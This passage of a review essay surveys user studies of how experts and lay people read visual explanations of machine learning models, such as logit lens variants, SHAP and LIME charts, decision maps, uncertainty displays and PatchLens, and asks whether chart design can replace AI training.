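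The logit lens is the most technical of the four. It treats every layer's state as if it were in the final layer's format, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that earlier layers may organise information very differently. A refinement named the tuned lens first translates the state with a correction learned separately for each layer:

p = softmax(W × (A × h + b))

Here h and W are the state and the final weights, as in the plain logit lens, and A and b are the learned correction. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the plain lens decoded the middle layers with only 5% to 8% accuracy, and the correction raised this to 30% to 36%. When the model produced the opposite of a word, such as "worst" for "best", the tuned lens showed the first signs of the process six layers earlier than the plain lens.

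The choice of lens can also reverse the impression that early layers give. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that in these layers the plain lens mostly ranked uncommon tokens first, while the tuned lens mostly ranked common ones first. According to the paper, the uncommon tokens probably appear because the vocabulary has so many of them. A reader who did not know this might invent another reason for the strange words.

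### Data scientists who misread the charts

People who work in the field may also lack this knowledge. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists examine a model that used US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used charts from a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each feature, and five used SHAP charts. All had a printed tutorial that explained the charts and outlined the mathematics. The researchers had planted several problems in the data and asked questions about the affected features.

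| Planted problem | Participants who identified it |
|---|---|
| For 10% of the high earners, the recorded age was 38, the average for the whole dataset | 4 of 11 |
| "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were separate categories of employer | 1 of 11 |
| Two features recorded the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary groups, such as 30 to 60 a week | 3 of 11 |

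The false ages made the predictions spike at 38, yet most participants did not trace the spike to missing data. They did better on two other questions. Ten doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would work well today, but they could have worked that out without any chart. Eight recognized that it is hard to improve a model from only 20 misclassified cases.

Nobody examined the model without charts, so the study cannot show whether the charts helped or hindered. There is more direct evidence that participants misread the charts, because few could accurately describe what they showed. Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists. Across the two studies, participants leaned towards putting the model into use even after noticing something suspicious, and some did so when the researchers had manipulated the explanations to make no sense. They trusted the tools partly because the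 tools were publicly available and produced charts. More experienced data scientists were less likely to accept the nonsensical explanations, which suggests that expertise helps but that the job title "data scientist" is a poor measure of it.

### Three kinds of expertise

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) recommends that researchers report domain, data analysis and AI expertise separately. A thorough check of the skin-photograph classifier would need all three, and few people have that combination. A dermatologist knows that a ruler beside a mole has no medical meaning, a statistician knows that 20 photographs are too few to judge the classifier's accuracy on a subgroup, and an engineer knows how the heatmap program calculates its colours.

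Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed user studies of AI systems that help people analyse data, and found that only 12 of 41 papers reported tests with the domain experts the systems were meant for. The other studies recruited only data analysts or crowd workers, who are paid to do short online tasks. The count of 41 seems to include some papers twice, since the methods section lists 37 studies, but the share is close to 30% either way.

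Lay participants are a doubtful substitute for doctors. According to the review, domain experts depend less on explanations of individual predictions because they can often judge a case from the raw data, and they care more about how the model works overall. The choice of participants may also explain why studies disagree about automation bias, the tendency to accept an AI recommendation over one's own judgement. Five of the studies that found it used crowd workers who had no stake in the decision, while all four that did not find it used domain experts on tasks that fitted their work. Because the tasks also differed, this comparison does not isolate the effect of expertise.

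Domain experts are rare in research on tools for changing models, where designers mostly consult machine learning experts, and in tests of explanations, where researchers often recruit the public. Yet practitioners and domain experts were the most common intended readers in Chatzimparmpas's survey. These surveys cover different papers, so their counts can't be combined, but they suggest that designers seldom involve their most common intended readers.

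### Whether decision maps are an exception

In *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision-Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models*, by contrast, Wang, Machado and Telea describe decision maps as particularly attractive for people who use machine learning but are not experts in how the algorithms work.

There is a good argument that reading a decision map takes domain knowledge but no knowledge of the algorithm. The map uses only the classifier's predictions, so the reader doesn't need to know whether they come from a neural network or a random forest. On the map of smartphone recordings, many of the misclassified points lay on the border between two kinds of activity performed without moving. Anyone familiar with the data would expect these to be harder to tell apart with a phone's motion sensors than different kinds of walking.

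However, the paper reports only measures of map quality and the authors' own reading of the maps, with no evidence from users. The authors also acknowledge that turning a map into a concrete finding takes significant effort and that users still find it hard to make decisions using the maps.

The advice on choosing a map method also assumes expertise, since users can follow it only if they already have opinions about projections and smooth boundaries. Readers can use a decision map without learning how the classifier works, but they need to understand how the map was made.

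### Acting on what the picture shows

A reader may interpret a picture correctly and still be unable to act on it. Xing and colleagues found 118 cases in which people used visual tools to guide the development of a model. Most often, in 39 cases, people adjusted hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. They changed the features in 28 cases, selected different samples in 25 and edited the data in 20. In a separate group of 23 cases, people acted outside the tool, mostly by setting parameters, writing code or supplying data directly.

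All this requires access to the model or its data. FINCH, for example, needs a dataset and a model saved with particular versions of Python and scikit-learn. A radiologist whose hospital has bought a classifier usually has neither the model file nor the training images. She can report a suspected shortcut to the manufacturer or disregard a diagnosis, but she can't retrain the classifier.

Language models are a partial exception, because anybody who uses one can reword the prompt. In the 2026 survey, prompt editing first appears as an action in 2022, and it is one reason recent tools address more end users. But rewording a prompt changes a particular answer without fixing the fault in the model.

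### Habit or necessity

These tools may require AI expertise because of designers' habits or because the task itself demands it. Several facts suggest that habit is the cause. Designers consult people like themselves and borrow chart formats that those people already know, as Kleinau and colleagues did. The recent move towards end users also shows that the audience can change. Lincroft and colleagues note that the usual software libraries for looking inside language models require familiarity with PyTorch, a toolkit for programming neural networks. PatchLens lets users perform some of the same operations by dragging, so those operations don't inherently require programming.

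Software could also prevent some of the errors in the table. A reliability diagram can show error bars by default, a decision map can fade where its inputs are far from the data, and a logit lens can apply the learned correction. This would shift some of the technical knowledge needed from the reader to the designer. Heatmaps are harder to fix because the picture alone cannot show that a bright feature is a shortcut. A program could remove the feature from many images and report how often the prediction changed, but someone would still have to choose which features to test.

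Users would still need some of this knowledge, since error bars are useless to a reader who does not know what they mean. Nuthalapati and colleagues built a tool in which the user types an observation about a chart, and the program highlights the relevant marks and adds a second chart if another format would show the point better. All three people they interviewed said that users still needed a basic understanding of visualisation and explainable AI to use it effectively. One was confused when the tool responded with a heatmap that did not make clear which patients belonged to the subgroup in question.

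Much of the AI knowledge now needed to read these pictures seems better explained by habit than by the task. Repairing a model does require such knowledge, because an engineer has to understand training to change it, whatever the chart looks like. But a doctor deciding whether to rely on a single diagnosis isn't repairing the model, so engineers' needs are a poor reason to give that doctor an engineer's chart.

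## What people without AI training make of the pictures

Lay people understand some charts of a model far better than others, which is the best argument for redesigning visual explanations. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, showed this with a model that recommends whether a bank should approve a loan. They recruited 818 people online, about three quarters of whom were beginners in machine learning or knew nothing about it. In the first part, 438 participants each saw seven loan decisions explained with one of six kinds of chart. They answered questions about whether the model would approve the loan, which feature mattered most, and which features counted for or against the applicant.

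| Chart | How it presents a feature's effect | Average comprehension score |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Bars pointing left or right | 41.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | Arrows that add up to the prediction | 39.7 |
| SHAP force plot | Coloured sections of a single bar | 38.7 |
| ELI5 | A coloured table of contributions | 36.3 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | Curves of how the prediction would change if the feature did | 23.9 |
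| Anchors | If-then rules that are enough to fix the prediction | 23.0 |

The first four charts show the size and direction of each effect directly, while readers of the last two have to work them out. The comparison somewhat favours the first four, because the questions were about exactly the information they display. But the gap is large, and a designer can close it by printing a number, without teaching readers machine learning.

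A patient may read a chart correctly and still trust an unreliable model, or distrust a model in general and still accept a wrong diagnosis from it. Experiments therefore need to measure understanding, trust and correct decisions separately, but most measure only one or two.

### Reading more than the picture shows

People who understand a picture may also draw conclusions from it that it does not support. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 adults in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The participants looked at simple models that classified a person's risk of a chronic disease as high or low, using measurements such as glucose level and body mass index (BMI). Each participant saw four explanations, each for a different disease and patient:

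- a decision surface, which is a coloured plot of how the prediction changes with two of the measurements while the others stay the same
- a bar chart of how important each measurement is to the model overall
- a counterfactual, written as a sentence about two of the measurements
- the model itself, drawn as a decision tree or written as an equation with a table of weights.

For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it confirmed or refuted and another that it could not settle. They could answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer".

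| Explanation | Correct on the statement it could settle | Kind of statement it could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | The two plotted measurements matter most for this person |
| Importance chart | 68% | A higher BMI raises the predicted risk |
| Counterfactual | 53% | The two listed measurements matter most for this person |
| The model itself | 50% | Several measurements have a certain combined effect |

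The result for decision surfaces suggests that lay people can read a picture of class boundaries. However, most participants answered "true" or "false" to the statement about which measurements matter most. The researchers had picked the two plotted measurements at random from those the model used, so the plot gave no grounds for either answer. A note beside the plot might prevent this mistake, but the study did not test one.

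Participants did best on the unanswerable statements when they had a counterfactual, but even then only 39% were correct, not much more than the third expected from guessing. With the importance chart or the model itself, people who got the unanswerable statement wrong were significantly more confident than those who got it right. The difference was not significant with decision surfaces or counterfactuals, so the evidence for overconfident misreading covers importance charts but not pictures of class boundaries.

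Xuan and colleagues conclude that easily understood explanations are more likely to mislead, but their data support a narrower claim. Participants understood the decision surface and the importance chart much better than the model itself, yet did not do significantly worse on the unanswerable statements when using them. Only the counterfactual, which was a sentence rather than a picture, differed clearly from the others. Some participants may also have been reluctant to answer "cannot infer". On average, participants chose it fewer than two times in eight, although it was correct four times.

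A lack of general skill with charts does not seem to explain these readers' difficulties. People who scored higher on a short test of reading graphs did slightly worse on the statements that could be judged from the explanations, and no better on the others. More educated participants did better on both kinds of statement.

### Why understanding can lower trust

In the loan experiment, people tended to trust the model less when their chart was easier to understand. Kaufman and colleagues had trained the model on census records in which 31% of men but only 11% of women qualified for a loan, so it favoured men. One of the seven cases showed a man and a woman identical in every feature except sex, and the model approved only one of them. People who understood the charts were more likely to notice the bias, and those who noticed it trusted the model less, which was sensible because the model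 was biased.

To test whether the bias caused the loss of trust, the researchers ran further surveys, changing one thing at a time. They report the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Change | Result | Size of effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the size of each effect on a chart that had left readers to infer it | People detected the bias more accurately | 0.22 |
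| Making the model fairer | Trust rose | 0.44 |
| Redrawing the chart so that people noticed the bias less | Trust rose | 0.19 |

In the last row, people trusted the model more with the redesigned chart, even though the model was as biased as before and they understood the chart about as well as the old one. Trust ratings alone would have made the redesign look like an improvement.

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) found that extra information can raise trust in an unfair model. Their model predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam, which lawyers in the United States must pass, and that everyone else would pass. Because most candidates pass, the model was 93.7% accurate, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been 94.8% accurate.

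In this experiment, 83 people judged whether each of eight candidates would pass. Everyone saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note about who had developed the model. One group saw only this. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third group saw those statistics plus charts comparing the candidate's scores with other people's and short profiles of three similar candidates. All of this information was correct, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

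The group with the most information followed the model's prediction 83% of the time, compared with 70% in the other two groups. It also gave the model an average trust score of 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the group with the least information. Of the mistakes this group made, 89% were made while following the model, compared with 75% in the other groups. The paper reports the share of correct judgements only for all participants together (67%), so it shows misplaced trust but not that the group with the most information made worse decisions overall.

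Twelve of the 28 people with the least information mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody in any group gave a completely correct description of the model's rule.

These findings are compatible with those of the loan experiment if trust depends on what the information reveals. The loan charts showed the effect of the applicant's sex, so anyone who understood them could see what was wrong with the model. The exam charts left out the effects of race and gender, so people could not have found the fault by studying them, and they seem to have taken the amount of detail as a sign of quality. Researchers could test this explanation by adding a bar for each feature's contribution to the exam display, where only the bars for race and gender would have any length. If the explanation is right, trust should fall even though the display would contain more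 information.

A lay reader might find the two kinds of display equally thorough. Only a reader who knows that a useful explanation would include the features' contributions can notice that the exam display leaves them out. Drawing the existing charts more clearly would not give readers that knowledge.

The quality of a heatmap explanation may make no difference to the people who see it. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), people judged images of faces with the help of an accurate model's predictions. They also saw heatmaps from that model, heatmaps from a model that had learned misleading clues, or random patterns. Neither the accurate nor the faulty heatmaps significantly changed people's accuracy, their trust in the predictions or their understanding of the model.

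### Marking the uncertain parts of an answer

A designer can show how uncertain a model is and let the user decide what to check, instead of explaining how the model works. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared three such displays. The 192 participants were US residents with a university degree who did not work in medicine. Each answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of replies from GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. Four of the eight replies were wrong. Participants could follow links in the replies or search the web before choosing between two answers.

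The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 48. The first saw no uncertainty information. The second saw a bar with a single uncertainty figure for the whole reply. The third saw a diagram of the reasoning, with an uncertainty figure for the main claim and for each argument for or against it. The fourth saw a token heatmap with the uncertain words in red.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
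|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| Bar for the whole reply | 65.7% | No significant change | No significant change | 61.7% |
| Diagram of reasoning steps | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| Red words | 73.0% | No significant change | No significant change | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed the share of correct answers. People with no display were already catching some of the errors, since they scored above the 50% they would have got by accepting every reply.

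The red words made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Agreement rose from 83% to 89% for right replies and from 52% to 57% for wrong ones. Half the replies were wrong, so the gain and the loss roughly cancelled out. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, their accuracy would rise by about five percentage points because they accepted more replies in general, but they would be no better at recognising a wrong one.

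Agreement may be higher because most words in such a reply stay unmarked, and readers may assume that unmarked words are reliable. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, similarly report that people rely even more on a plain answer than on one containing an expression of certainty such as "It's definitely". They also asked bilingual people whether they would rely on an AI's answer to a difficult geography question or look it up. Participants were more likely to disregard an expression of doubt in Japanese than in English, so a warning that works in one language may fail in another.

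By contrast, people who saw the diagram of reasoning steps checked outside sources less and were less confident in their own answers, although they did not agree with the AI more often. Some apparently relied on the diagram instead of checking. One participant said the tool seemed to "summarize all key information". But the diagram was not a reliable substitute for checking, because its figures came from the AI's own estimates, which were often overconfident.

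The experiment cannot show that the level of detail alone caused these differences, because the displays also used different charts and methods of estimating uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues did not select replies with good uncertainty estimates, because they wanted to test the displays as people would encounter them in practice. Better-calibrated estimates might still help people make correct decisions.

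### Letting beginners experiment

A beginner can also test a model directly instead of looking at a finished chart. Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop where 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine learning research used the logit lens through a document of Python code. Ten of the students had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, the usual format for logit lens results.

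Nine of the ten students who completed the exercise found signs of potentially interesting behaviour. One wrote a prompt that paired "man" with "woman", "king" with "queen" and "actor" with "actress", and ended with "pilot". Several layers ranked "steward" highly before the final layer predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot". But the student did not know how to draw a general conclusion about the model from this. Another student produced more versions of a prompt than they had time to read.

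The researchers concluded that the main barrier was designing experiments rather than understanding the technique. Answering even simple questions in code was laborious, and good prompts were hard to write because the logit lens works best when the next token is predictable. Several students also asked for a way to change the model's states as well as view them, which is one reason PatchLens includes activation patching.

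People can use PatchLens without writing code, and its guided exercises start from prompts the designers have already tested. Ten other philosophy students tried the first complete version, and the nine who rated it gave it an average usability score of 52 out of 100, below the 68 usually considered acceptable. The designers then added more guidance.

For the main comparison, Lincroft and colleagues recruited 61 people with no formal background in AI and assigned 32 to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer, an interactive website that shows how the parts of a small language model work together. They report that an earlier study found people learned more from Transformer Explainer than from blog posts or videos, so it was a demanding comparison. Each participant spent about an hour on the study, which ended with a test of 13 multiple-choice questions.

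| Measure | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of correct answers, out of 13 | 7.4 | 8.7 |
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Mentioned trouble using the controls | 35% | 10% |
| Mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge | 10% | 45% |

The test did not detect a difference in knowledge between people who used PatchLens and people who used Transformer Explainer. The 95% range for the true difference runs from 2.8 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.3 more, so PatchLens may teach noticeably less but is unlikely to teach much more. Part of the gap came from a question about the model's "weights", a term that only Transformer Explainer uses. Participants took no test beforehand, so the results do not show how much anyone learned.

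The difference in prompts is much clearer, but how the tools work partly explains it. PatchLens displays nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its exercises encourage users to try their own. Transformer Explainer opens with an example on the screen, and nine of its users never ran a prompt.

What PatchLens users wrote is more informative than how many wrote. One exercise refers to an earlier conversation about a favourite colour, which never took place, to show that a model has access only to what is in its prompt. Three participants rebuilt this test with their own content, and one asked the model for the name of the participant's mother, supposedly mentioned the day before. Beginners can evidently reuse a good question once they have seen one. This overcomes part of the barrier from the workshop, but they still have to judge how far a single result applies to other prompts.

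PatchLens users also tended to overrate what they had learned. They rated their own understanding higher than their test results on six of the nine topics, while Transformer Explainer users did so on one. One of the three topics on which PatchLens users scored lowest was the difference between a model being confident and being correct, even though they had just spent an hour looking at token probabilities.

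*Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) also found that people can use explanation tools without programming. Ten beginners and ten machine learning experts were asked to produce and interpret three kinds of chart in DashAI, a program for training models through menus. Between 80% and 100% of participants completed each task. Beginners tended to trust the system more and to be more satisfied with the explanations, though the difference in satisfaction was not quite statistically significant. Experts wanted more detail.

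Satisfaction did not differ significantly whether the experiment showed the charts one after another or together. All participants had the charts, and none had to decide whether a prediction was right, so the beginners' greater trust may have been as misplaced as the trust in the exam model.

*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for domain experts that places if-then rules taken from a model next to feature attributions from three methods, so that users can see where the explanations disagree. Two visualisation experts and a meteorologist tried the tool on weather data. All three could identify the features behind a prediction, but two were unsure whether they understood why the model had made it. The meteorologist, who knew the least about explainable AI, found it hardest to connect the rules with the attributions. Three people are too few to establish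 a pattern, but their sessions suggest that knowing about weather does not make up for inexperience with AI explanations.

### Practising on a model's mistakes

If a better picture is not enough, a short exercise might teach people when to rely on a model. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested such an exercise with 234 people, who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants judged each review themselves, then saw the model's answer, with the ten words that had influenced it most highlighted, and could change their own. The model classified 80% of the reviews correctly, but nobody told the participants this.

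After judging ten reviews, 177 participants did a debugging exercise on eight more reviews, in which they corrected the highlighting, judged whether the model was right and received feedback. The other 57 judged the same eight reviews in the ordinary way. Everyone then judged another ten.

The exercise did not make people better at judging when the model was right. Among those who did it, the share of correct answers fell from 67% to 63%. Accepting every answer from the model would have scored 80%. When they initially disagreed with the model, they switched to its answer 28% of the time after the exercise, down from 34%. Participants in general thought the model was right about fewer than 60% of the reviews, and the exercise did not correct this estimate.

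The fall in accuracy was statistically significant, but it is weak evidence that the exercise did harm. When He and colleagues compared changes in reliance across all the groups, including the one that had no exercise, they found no significant difference. Tiredness may have contributed to the fall, since the session took 51 minutes on average.

The exercise may also have misled participants about the model's accuracy. The researchers included as many wrong answers from the model as right ones to encourage a critical attitude, so participants practised on a model that appeared far less reliable than the one they went on to use. An exercise with two errors in every ten reviews would have given them a more accurate impression.

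Lincroft and colleagues cite other short courses with conflicting results. One explained how ChatGPT works and where it fails, but people accepted ChatGPT's wrong recommendations as often as before and ignored more of its correct ones. A two-hour workshop made participants better at judging a model's responses. It remains unclear which kinds of training work, or how long the effect lasts.

### What would show that design can replace training

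In these experiments, design has made it possible for people without programming skills to inspect and change the internal states of a large language model, and for most lay people to read a plot of a class boundary after a short introduction. The remaining difficulties depend less on how the pictures are drawn. Users still have to notice what a picture leaves out, judge how far one result applies to other cases, and recognise when a particular answer is wrong.

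None of the experiments shows whether AI expertise is what people need in order to overcome these remaining barriers. Most of them tested only lay people. The DashAI study included experts, but did not measure whether anyone made correct decisions. A suitable trial would give both trained and untrained people either the original chart or the redesigned one, then ask them to accept or reject a series of the model's answers. Redesign would have removed the need for training if the results looked like these invented figures:

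| | Correct decisions with the original chart | Correct decisions with the redesigned chart |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI training | 75% | 76% |
| People without AI training | 60% | 75% |

If both groups improved by ten points instead, the new chart would be better for everyone, but training would matter as much as before. The trial would need about four times as many people as a test of a single difference of the same size, because it compares two differences with each other.

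The model's error rate should match the one people will meet in practice, and the researchers should report people's decisions separately for the model's right and wrong answers. Otherwise, a chart that only makes people agree with the model more often could seem to improve their judgment. Adding one group that sees no chart and another that sees accurate but irrelevant data would show whether the redesigned chart helps because of what it shows about the model.

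The trained participants might also do no better than the untrained ones with either chart, since many of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study misread charts made for people like them. In that case, neither simpler drawing nor more training would be the obvious remedy, and designers would have to look for different information to show.
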